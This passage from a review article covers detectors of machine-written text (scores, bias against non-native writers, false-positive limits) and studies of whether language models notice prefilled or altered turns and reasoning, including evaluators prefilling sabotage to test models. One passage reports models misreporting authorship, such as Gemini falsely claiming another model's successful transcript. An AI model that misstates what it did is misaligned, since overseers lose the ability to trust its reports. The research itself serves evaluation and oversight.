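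*SpecDetect* (2025) turns this into a detector. It applies a Fourier transform to the sequence of log-probabilities and uses the total energy as its score, with low energy suggesting machine-written text. By a standard identity, the average energy of the sequence, once centred on its mean, equals the number of tokens times the variance. The score therefore measures how widely the log-probabilities spread and ignores their order.

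That spread can still add information to the average. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models continue the openings of Chinese texts and compared ten detection scores. SpecDetect had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. The next best established method was Binoculars, at 0.874, while mean log-probability had 0.743 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.725.

The method needs long texts, because short ones may contain too few drops to measure. For single sentences in documents that a person began and GPT-3 finished, Luo and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for SpecDetect and 0.91 for mean log-probability. Sampling settings also matter, because above a temperature of about 1.2, machine text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed the score.

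*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, also from 2026, describes a related method that focuses on the least probable tokens in each text, much as Min-K% does to detect training data.

### Using the order of the token scores

Some methods do depend on token order. Lastde, which *C-ReD* also describes, treats the token probabilities as a time series and divides the average log-probability by a measure of how varied the series' patterns are at several scales. In Yang and colleagues' test, its AUROC was 0.835, clearly higher than log-probability alone but lower than SpecDetect.

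In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) use token order to correct the scores of existing detectors. They found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores vary most at the start of a text. Their method converts each token's score into a probability that a machine wrote it, then repeatedly adjusts that probability based on those of neighbouring tokens, giving the first tokens little weight. This reduces the effect of a single human-looking token in a machine-looking stretch.

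They trained the correction on text from Llama 2 and tested it on text from three models. The correction raised the average AUROC of mean log-probability from 0.72 to 0.81 and that of log-rank from 0.72 to 0.83. On an easier set of essays, it raised the AUROC of log-probability only from 0.96 to 0.98. It was less reliable for Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC on essays from one version of ChatGPT fell from 0.89 to 0.63.

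The correction has only four weights to learn, but it needs labelled examples. For log-probability and log-rank, most of the gain came from discounting the first tokens, so these results are stronger evidence for ignoring the unstable start of a text than for using relations between neighbouring tokens.

### How much each token depends on earlier context

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, score every token twice with the same model, first with all the preceding text and then with only the token just before it. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two distributions, their score for a token is

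$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

The first term is the gain in log-probability from the earlier context, and the second is the expected gain if the token came from $p_t$. If the full context raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the gain is 3.3 bits. If the expected gain was 2 bits, the token scores +1.3. The method, CPD, adds up these scores and divides the sum by the expected standard deviation. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

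The score is the difference between two simpler ones. The first is excess surprisal with the sign reversed, as in Fast-DetectGPT. The second is the equivalent for the short context, with the average still taken over $p_t$. Tang and colleagues tested both parts and their difference on three recent English benchmarks, averaging over tokens:

| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context only | 0.421 | 0.722 | 0.879 |
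| Preceding token only, sign reversed | 0.928 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| Difference | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.983 |

Each part alone detected machine text poorly on at least one benchmark, but the difference between them worked well on all three. The second row implies that words in machine text were harder to predict from the preceding token alone than their predictability from the full context would suggest. Subtracting one part from the other also cancels some of the variation among texts by the same kind of author.

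The complete CPD method had an average AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.779 for NTS, the best of seven earlier scores. NTS measures how much a text's score changes between a high and a low temperature. At a false-positive rate of 5%, CPD caught between 66% and 93% of the machine-written texts, depending on the benchmark.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of scoring model. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, CPD's AUROC on GEN fell from 0.942 to 0.804. The average score of the machine texts barely changed, from 4.57 to 4.62, but that of the human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49. A well-calibrated model would give human texts an average score near zero, as the base model did, but post-training disturbed this calibration.

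## When do those detectors misjudge human or machine writing?

A detector that treats predictable text as a sign of a machine can wrongly flag people who write predictably. The best-known evidence, from the first months of ChatGPT, is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on human-written essays. Of these, 91 were TOEFL essays (the TOEFL is a test of English for non-native speakers) from a Chinese forum, and 88 were by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the US ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

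### How large is the bias against non-native writers?

The two groups of writers also differed in age and assigned task. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's word choices, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the US essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. Part of that rise may be correct detection, since ChatGPT had edited those essays. The fall is harder to explain that way, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

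Like learners, researchers who are not native English speakers may write text with low perplexity. Liang and colleagues also scored the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035).

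Later evidence is mixed. Turnitin reported that its own commercial detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper raises the question of bias against autistic writers, but the evidence for it is so far anecdotal.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) cites several studies that found higher false-positive rates for non-native writers, but warns that subject matter, disciplinary conventions or personal habits could also raise these writers' scores. It therefore compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts. Studies also need to control for proficiency, and *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) has separate sets of essays by proficient non-native speakers and by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

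Peer reviews offer indirect evidence that at least one newer detector doesn't have a large bias against non-native writers. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) reports that Binoculars flagged as machine-written only six of the roughly 32,700 reviews submitted to ICLR for its 2019 to 2022 conferences, which predate ChatGPT. Nobody recorded the reviewers' first languages, but the field is international, and an error rate near 61% for non-native writers would have produced thousands of flags. However, reviewers are experts writing about their own subject, so this is weak evidence about language learners.

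The bias was large in the detectors of early 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2. We can't assume that the 61% figure applies to a current detector without a new test, or that a low average error rate holds for every group of writers.

### Why instructions make machine text harder to detect

Many tests of detectors have a model continue the opening of a human text, but people mostly use assistants by giving them instructions. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They gave OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open assistant, the same human openings or questions either alone or inside an instruction, such as a request to continue the text for about 150 words. The detectors never saw the instruction. With small Qwen3.5 models as scorers, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC over seven datasets was 0.715 without instructions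 and 0.515 with them.

The cause lies mostly in the cross-entropy with which both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare a text's surprisal. Per token, Fast-DetectGPT's difference is

$$H(p_1, p_2) - \bar{s} = H(p_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) - \bar{s}$$

where $p_1$ supplies the alternatives and $p_2$ scores them. On most datasets, instructions left the surprisal of the machine text about the same but lowered the cross-entropy. Suppose human text has a surprisal and a cross-entropy of 3.0 bits each, so the difference is zero. Machine text without instructions might have 2.5 and 2.9, a difference of 0.4. If instructions lower the cross-entropy to 2.6, the difference shrinks to 0.1, and the machine text looks almost human.

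Either term can cause the drop. On encyclopedia questions and general explanations, it came mostly from lower entropy. On one set of news articles and on Wikipedia text, it came mostly from closer agreement between the two scoring models. For stories, surprisal rose instead, because the hidden prompt made them more varied.

Some other detectors generate alternative continuations and compare the text with them, but they can't give the generator the instruction that shaped the original. Adding this comparison to Lastde lowered its average AUROC across five assistants from 0.762 to 0.464.

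Simple scores did better in the same test. Mean entropy reached 0.812 and mean log-probability 0.772, compared with 0.588 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.599 for Binoculars. Human text generally had higher entropy here, so low entropy indicated machine writing.

Wang and colleagues add a measure of how sharply entropy rises and falls along the text. They reason that people spread information fairly evenly, while a model alternates between predictable stretches and a few points where the text could go several ways. For every local peak in entropy, they measure its prominence, which is how far entropy must fall from that peak before it can climb to a higher one. Their score, RelPPR, is

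$$\text{RelPPR} = \frac{1}{\bar{H}} \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in \text{peaks}} \text{Prom}(t)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{H}$ the mean entropy. Take five positions with entropies of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1 bits. The peak of 4 has a prominence of 3 and the peak of 3 has a prominence of 1, so the score is (4/5)/2.2 = 0.36. Entropies of 2, 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 2 have the same mean but a score of only 0.09.

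RelPPR had the best average AUROC, 0.871, but scored only 0.563 on biomedical answers of about 30 words, where the entropy of human technical writing fluctuated much like that of machine text. Flagging a researcher's work as machine-written because of its dense terminology would be as unfair as flagging a language learner's because of its plain vocabulary.

### The choice of scoring model

The failure on instructed text depends on which model does the scoring. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with nine scoring models. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

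| Scoring model | Mean entropy | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.837 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.780 | 0.230 | 0.652 | 0.804 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.625 | 0.642 | 0.835 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.761 | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.759 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.414 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.602 |

The ranking of the methods reverses with Falcon 7B, the 2023 model that Binoculars was designed around. So two-model detectors break down when combined with newer scoring models, not in general. This may be because newer base models were trained on a lot of assistant-written text, which makes their predictions more similar to those of their post-trained versions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

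*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) reports the same dependence on the scoring models in a stricter test, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human texts. Binoculars caught 41% of machine texts with the Falcon pair and 0.7% with a pair of Gemma 4 models. Upgrading the scoring models without retesting the detector can therefore make it miss almost all machine text.

When Wang and colleagues had four assistants score their own texts, Binoculars averaged 0.900. A close relative of the model that wrote the text may not be a good enough scorer. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on different amounts of the same social media posts. On the first copy's posts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.815 when that copy did the scoring, 0.720 when the original Llama model did, and 0.690 when the second copy did.

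### Perfect on peer reviews, poor on the web

The same detector can perform very differently across studies. Demetrio and colleagues had a service based on GPT-4o write 81,850 reviews of ICLR papers, and the detector Binoculars flagged all of them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested detectors before using them to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. With Qwen2.5-7B models, Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.702 on English text, so they dropped that version and kept the one based on Falcon.

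The peer reviews were an easy case because one family of models wrote all of them from three nearly identical prompts, most were several hundred words long, and nobody edited them. The web study's labelled texts came from many models and several genres, and its weak version of Binoculars used a different scoring pair. Every review was written to instructions, so the perfect result does show that instructed text can be detected in at least some cases.

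Binoculars also flagged 327 of the 46,748 reviews that people submitted for the 2025 conference. At its error rate on the older reviews, we would expect about nine false alarms, so most of the 327 probably involved a language model, unless human reviewing style had changed. Demetrio and colleagues rightly decline to claim this about any particular review.

### Language, length and editing

Visokay and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of human benchmark texts. The Falcon version of Binoculars caught 73% of the machine-written texts in a large English benchmark, but only 15% of those in a collection of texts in other languages. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts, caught 72% of the English texts and 36% of the non-English ones. The related commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 71% of the same non-English texts, so those texts contain signs of machine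 authorship that the open detectors miss.

Short texts give every detector less evidence. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) found that Binoculars separated human from machine text better as length increased, up to somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced the share of machine texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught from 72% to 32%, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. Binoculars was stable in that test. RADAR, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts, a more harmful error than missing machine text.

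Editing can make detectors miss machine text or wrongly flag human text. Rewording makes machine text harder to catch, and Shportko and Verbitsky found that it hurt Binoculars more than it hurt a trained classifier. Shill and Nandi applied the same edits to human texts, which most earlier evaluations had left unedited. Some changes to characters and formatting that readers would barely notice, if at all, made detectors flag nearly all of the edited human texts. Cleaning up the text before scoring reversed most of this effect, but it can't reverse changes in wording.

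Their results also show that AUROC can mislead. Automatic paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five of nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. The paraphrased texts had more uniform scores, so fewer of them ranked below human texts, but fewer also reached the extreme values the threshold required.

### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold that works on the texts used to set it can work poorly on others. Suppose human texts have Binoculars scores averaging 1.00, machine texts average 0.80, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. Flagging everything below 0.90 catches 98% of machine texts and 2% of human ones. If a new assistant's texts average 0.90 with the same standard deviation, that threshold catches only half of them. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would catch 84%, but it would also flag 16% of human texts.

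Published detectors do worse on text from newer assistants. In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) built a benchmark from the output of 17 recent models, including human texts that a model had polished or rewritten. Detectors with AUROCs above 0.9 on older benchmarks did much worse on it. To improve detection, they trained the scoring model itself so that Fast-DetectGPT's score is near zero for human text and near a chosen positive value for machine text. This training sacrifices accurate next-token prediction for better detection, and it raised the average AUROC on one half of the benchmark to 0.935.

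Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate human from machine writing. Dawkins and colleagues tested Binoculars on short social media posts. For posts by GPT-4o-mini, a threshold fitted to similar posts raised the detector's accuracy from 68% to 76%. When that model was fine-tuned on real posts, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.56, too low for any threshold to work well. People's accuracy was also low, at 61% on posts by the ordinary GPT-4o and 54% on posts by a fine-tuned version.

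A detector can also flag human text more often than its threshold was set to allow. Open Pangram's threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Hardly any of those pages can be machine-written. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

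If the error rates are known, a detector can still measure a whole population. When a share $\theta$ of pages is machine-written, the expected share of flagged pages is

$$f = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches and FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives $(f - \text{FPR})/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72% of machine text and has a false-positive rate of 5%, the estimate is 22%. Someone who trusted the nominal rate of 1% would get 27%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, and estimated that about 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The correction tells us nothing about which pages those are.

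### Putting a limit on false positives

An operator who might accuse individuals needs evidence that the false-positive rate is low for their kind of text. If a detector flags none of $n$ human texts, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no false alarms in 1,000 texts therefore supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the false-alarm rate. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no false alarms. These sample sizes apply to each genre or group of writers separately.

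Cui and colleagues ran this type of check on 7,521 human texts from eight genres, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. A detector passed if the upper limit on its false-positive rate was at most 1% in every genre. Their own method, NormDetect, cleans up the text and combines the Binoculars score with a small classifier trained for each genre. NormDetect passed and caught 55.5% of machine texts, compared with 50.5% for Binoculars on cleaned text. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60% but failed. It wrongly flagged 21 human texts, while NormDetect wrongly flagged eight.

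A classifier fine-tuned for the task caught 83%, with only seven false alarms in total, but failed the check in at least one genre. That failure is weak evidence against it, because a good detector can fail the check by chance when a genre has few texts. RADAR failed the same check with two false alarms, which must both have been in the smallest genre, which had only 521 texts.

Conformal methods set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate within a chosen limit. One that Cui and colleagues tested uses the scores of known human texts to set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. The guarantee holds on average for new human texts of the same kind, so it doesn't cover a new group of writers. On cleaned text, this method had five false alarms instead of seven but caught 47% of machine texts instead of 50.5%.

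Another option is to flag a page as machine-written only when two dissimilar detectors agree. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and the Falcon version of Binoculars made almost unrelated mistakes on human text. Both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, or about 0.3%. Requiring agreement also misses more machine text, because a page goes unflagged if either detector misses it.

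### Trained detectors and frontier models as judges

Trained detectors can learn features of wording that a single probability score leaves out. On essays and scientific texts that a person and a model wrote together, the trained detector Open Pangram flagged 94%, while Binoculars, which uses a probability score, flagged 34%. The two were about equal on fully machine-written English.

General-purpose assistants can now also detect machine-written text when asked who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the detector Pangram 4.1 on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. The assistants received one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no examples or web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and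 Pangram none.

By the calculation above, zero errors in 9,687 texts puts Pangram's false-positive rate below about 0.03% on texts like these. Such an average could still hide a higher rate for a small group of writers. The error rate also rose on newer text. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, Carbon flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram considered human, and other assistants flagged up to 5%. Some of these may be Pangram's misses, since nobody verified who wrote the articles. (One of the study's authors works at Pangram.)

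The assistants are now cheaper. At list prices, judging 1,000 documents of average length cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Assistants have only recently become good at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o labelled only 55% of texts correctly in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 labelled 94% correctly in 2026. Cheaper open models are less safe to use, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mislabelled about 14% of the fully human texts in that sample as machine-written.

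An assistant also gives reasons that a person can check, but those reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On human ideas that a model had put into words, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument. But changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts, no more than running the same prompt twice did, so the date seldom decided the verdict.

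Lightly edited text remains the hardest case for the assistants, partly because people disagree about the right answer. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks count a person's text as machine prose after any rewriting by a model, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. If a student had a model correct a few sentences and an assistant judged the text human-written, that judgment would be wrong under the first definition and right under the second.

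## Does a model register that its own words were replaced?

A chat model normally receives the whole conversation again before each reply, including its own earlier turns, which the sender can change. A prefill is text that someone else puts in the model's turn as if the model had written it. It can be the opening words of a reply, a stretch of reasoning or a whole earlier reply.

Evaluators use prefills to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. For example, they can test whether a model would continue sabotaging a research project by writing the first acts of sabotage into its history and observing what it does next. The result is hard to interpret if the model treats inserted text differently from its own. Such a difference could appear in its next-token probabilities or in what it writes about the conversation, and these two measures often give different results.

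### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey had chat models read replies to 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work, and recorded the entropy of their predictions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of four other models. The gap was largest when the replies were in the assistant's turn, but it remained when they were in the user's turn or had no chat formatting. Llama's replies might have been easier to predict for any model, so they repeated the test with five models, each reading its own replies and those of the other four. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies.

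Asvin G. and Lindsey report that, overall, a model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. That ratio can't hold for every comparison, because the gap between a model's own replies and other models' replies grew with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. Base models didn't show this gap. The base version of Llama showed none on replies written by the chat version, and the base version of OLMo-3 32B showed none on its own text.

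In saved versions of OLMo, the effect first appears after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extends it to the other formats, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widens it. The first two stages don't train the model on text it is currently generating, so the effect doesn't require such training.

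Lower entropy doesn't show that a model represents who wrote the text, although Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the effect as implicit recognition. They also suggest a simpler explanation. Post-training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens, and a context with few surprising tokens might make its next predictions even more confident.

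### How surprisal affects the next prediction

To test that last step, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, appended one token and measured the entropy of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens from 20 different ranks. If $H$ is the entropy before the appended token, $S$ the token's surprisal and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results fitted

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

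The left side is the relative change in entropy, and the fraction on the right is the relative excess surprisal. The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in a conversation. Here is an invented example with $H = 2$ nats and $a = 0.2$:

| Surprisal of the appended token | Next entropy on web text ($\beta = 0$) | Next entropy in a conversation ($\beta = -0.3$) |
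|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 nats | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 nats | 2.4 | 1.8 |

A token exactly as surprising as expected leaves entropy unchanged on web text but lowers it in a conversation. But the conversation contexts all ended where the reply begins, so entropy may not keep falling as strongly through the reply.

The formula also makes a prediction about long generated texts. Excess surprisal averages zero when a model samples at temperature 1, so with $\beta$ near zero, entropy should stay level. At lower temperatures the average excess is negative, so entropy should fall. The base Llama model did both, and its entropy rose at a high temperature. (Cao and colleagues had found a slow rise in text sampled from base models, which the 20 continuations per temperature here may have been too few to show.)

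To investigate how the network produces the correlation between surprisal and later entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states by the surprisal of the token just read and averaged the states in each group. Without changing the text, they then pushed the hidden states in the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers towards one of these averages, a technique called steering. Steering towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprisal lowered it.

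The network also has hidden states that track entropy, but steering along them across a range of 0.93 nats moved output entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 on web text. That test used fewer layers and stronger steering, so the comparison is not exact. The comparison is still good evidence that an internal representation of surprisal affects how confident this model is in its next predictions. It is not yet known how much of the gap between own and foreign text this effect explains.

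### Spoken reports use a different mechanism

When asked to "think of a food" and explain its interest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose the same food far more consistently than the base model did, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first word. When Asvin G. and Lindsey started the reply with "Haggis is", entropy in the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis, whereas in the base model it was lower. The instruct model could also report a prefill in words.

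They then told the chat model that its reply had a 50% chance of starting with inserted text and, after it had answered, asked whether it did. To find out what the model's verdict depended on, they edited its cache. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token it has processed and uses them at later positions. Researchers can overwrite the vectors for the user's request with those of another request, which changes the information available at later positions but leaves the text of the conversation the same.

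In one test, the model chose its own food and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers replaced the vectors for the open request with those for "Describe haggis", the model reported a prefill that didn't exist. This happened with all eight subjects they tried, but it depended on when they made the change.

The reverse test used real prefills in five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered a report. The model answered "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Replacing the vectors so that the stored request matched the inserted topic lowered that probability below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

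The change worked even when it was made after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. By then, the surprisal of every token in the reply and the hidden states the model had computed while reading them were fixed. The verdict therefore depends on a comparison the model makes when it has to answer, between the topic stored with the request and the topic of the reply.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the surprisal representation contributes to the verdict. They split the effect of the replaced vectors into a part along the directions that track surprisal and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding the remainder reproduced the full effect. This is strong evidence of two mechanisms when the topics don't match, but only in one model. A prefill on the right topic in the wrong style might trigger a report through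 another mechanism.

### Replacing a word while the model writes

In the tests of spoken reports, Llama was warned that someone might have inserted text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) changed the replies of 19 open-weight models during generation, without warning them. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 substitutes, for 10,100 trials per model. Three of the 19 models also labelled all the replies by majority vote.

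Mean surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in the untouched answer for every model, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Yet fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Rise in entropy (nats) | Remarked on an odd word | Said a word was substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 0.92 | 13% | 0.0% |
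| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1% | 0.0% |

A large rise in surprisal did not make models more likely to comment on the odd word. Between 62% and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on it. Replies that did comment on the word usually gave a false explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" by mistake, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the odd word to a typo in the user's question.

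The rise in surprisal is weaker evidence of detection than it may seem. The models always picked their most likely token, and the measurement leaves out the inserted word. Higher surprisal therefore means that the models gave their top choices lower probability, which could happen after any nonsense in the context. Entropy rose by more than surprisal in all 19 models, so excess surprisal fell. Cetoli also compared the tokens after each replacement with the average of the whole clean answer, rather than with the tokens that follow "the" in that answer. Some of the smaller rises could come from this difference in position.

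The test also made it hard for a model to report the replacement, because the software kept replacing "the" and so no reply could name the missing word. Qwen2.5-32B came as close as it could when it wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The near absence of reports therefore shows that these models rarely volunteer the right explanation, but not that they would fail to give it if asked.

### Asking a model whether it wrote the text

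In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models directly. They used questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, because a model might reject a harmful prefill for its content. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text into its response that argued for the other option. After the model had replied, they asked whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

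The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of prefills a model flagged and the share of genuine replies it accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on altered reasoning with no false positives, which means it flagged about 35% of those prefills. It flagged a similar share of inserted reply openings but only 9% of invented earlier replies. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

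Wang and colleagues separately measured resistance, meaning that the model's final answer departed from the position in the prefill. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of altered reasoning. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, and the two depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the prefills, Claude Opus 4.5's odds of flagging them rose by a factor of 4.7, but resistance changed little. When the prefill argued against the model's usual preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7.

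The difference was even larger on questions about ethics and power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake or criticised the question, and almost never attributed the text to someone else.

Detection also depended on how the researchers asked. In a comparison of wordings, balanced accuracy on altered reasoning was 72% with the standard question and 96% when the model could reason before answering. Removing the phrase "prefill attack" lowered accuracy in every condition. The 67.6% is therefore closer to a lower limit on this model's ability than to a fixed measure of it.

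In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were much less able to detect changes to their reasoning. They altered half of the models' reasoning traces on science, mathematics and general-knowledge problems and warned the models that the traces might have been changed. Accuracy was generally only modestly above 50%, and often too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Even when the second half of their reasoning was deleted, the models frequently failed to detect it. Without a warning, accuracy was at chance.

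The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so whatever ability they had was probably a general one for spotting odd reasoning. In another test on the general-knowledge problems, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change to look for. They located an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but located a deleted or reworded step only a few per cent of the time.

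### Clues from success and formatting

A model can correctly deny writing a text without being able to recognise its own writing. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts of programming work and asked who had produced them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. After reading a successful transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrongly claimed it and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

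Formatting could also reveal whether a model had written the messages. When the evaluation software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added markers that the tested models received but researchers couldn't see in the transcript viewer. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these markers as proof that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

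In the preference test, 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging altered reasoning mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible tag that opened the reasoning block. But the tag can't be the whole reason, because published examples of its unaltered replies in the same test also contain a reasoning block, and the model flagged no unaltered replies under the standard question. Its stated reasons may therefore not be what determined its answers.

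Style was probably a more important cue. When Wang and colleagues had the prefill writer imitate five of Claude Opus 4.5's own replies, detection fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero for the other two types of prefill. Resistance fell less.

### Why the results conflict

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that prompting explains a large part of the disagreement. They gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. When they asked how likely it was that the turn had been altered, Claude Opus 4.6 separated replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering when they only asked the models to continue. Cetoli's near-zero result and Claude Opus 4.5's 67.6% are therefore compatible, because only the second came from asking a model about tampering.

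Napa and colleagues warned their models, so a lack of prompting can't explain their weak results. The choice of models probably matters. Most of the open models in the preference test also failed to flag ordinary prefills. The strongest results came from closed Claude models, which Napa and colleagues couldn't test because providers of closed models don't let outsiders prefill hidden reasoning.

The tasks also provided different clues. A prefill stating a preference for blockbusters contradicts a stable preference of the model's, and one about haggis departs from a topic the model has already settled on, but replacing one correct derivation with another does neither. Asvin G. and Lindsey also chose subjects in which prefills reliably triggered reports, so their high probabilities don't estimate how often Llama would detect a typical prefill.

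Even with the same model, accuracy varied with both the material and the wording. The table gives balanced accuracy on harmless transcripts, where 50% is guessing:

| Model and material | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Detailed explanation of prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
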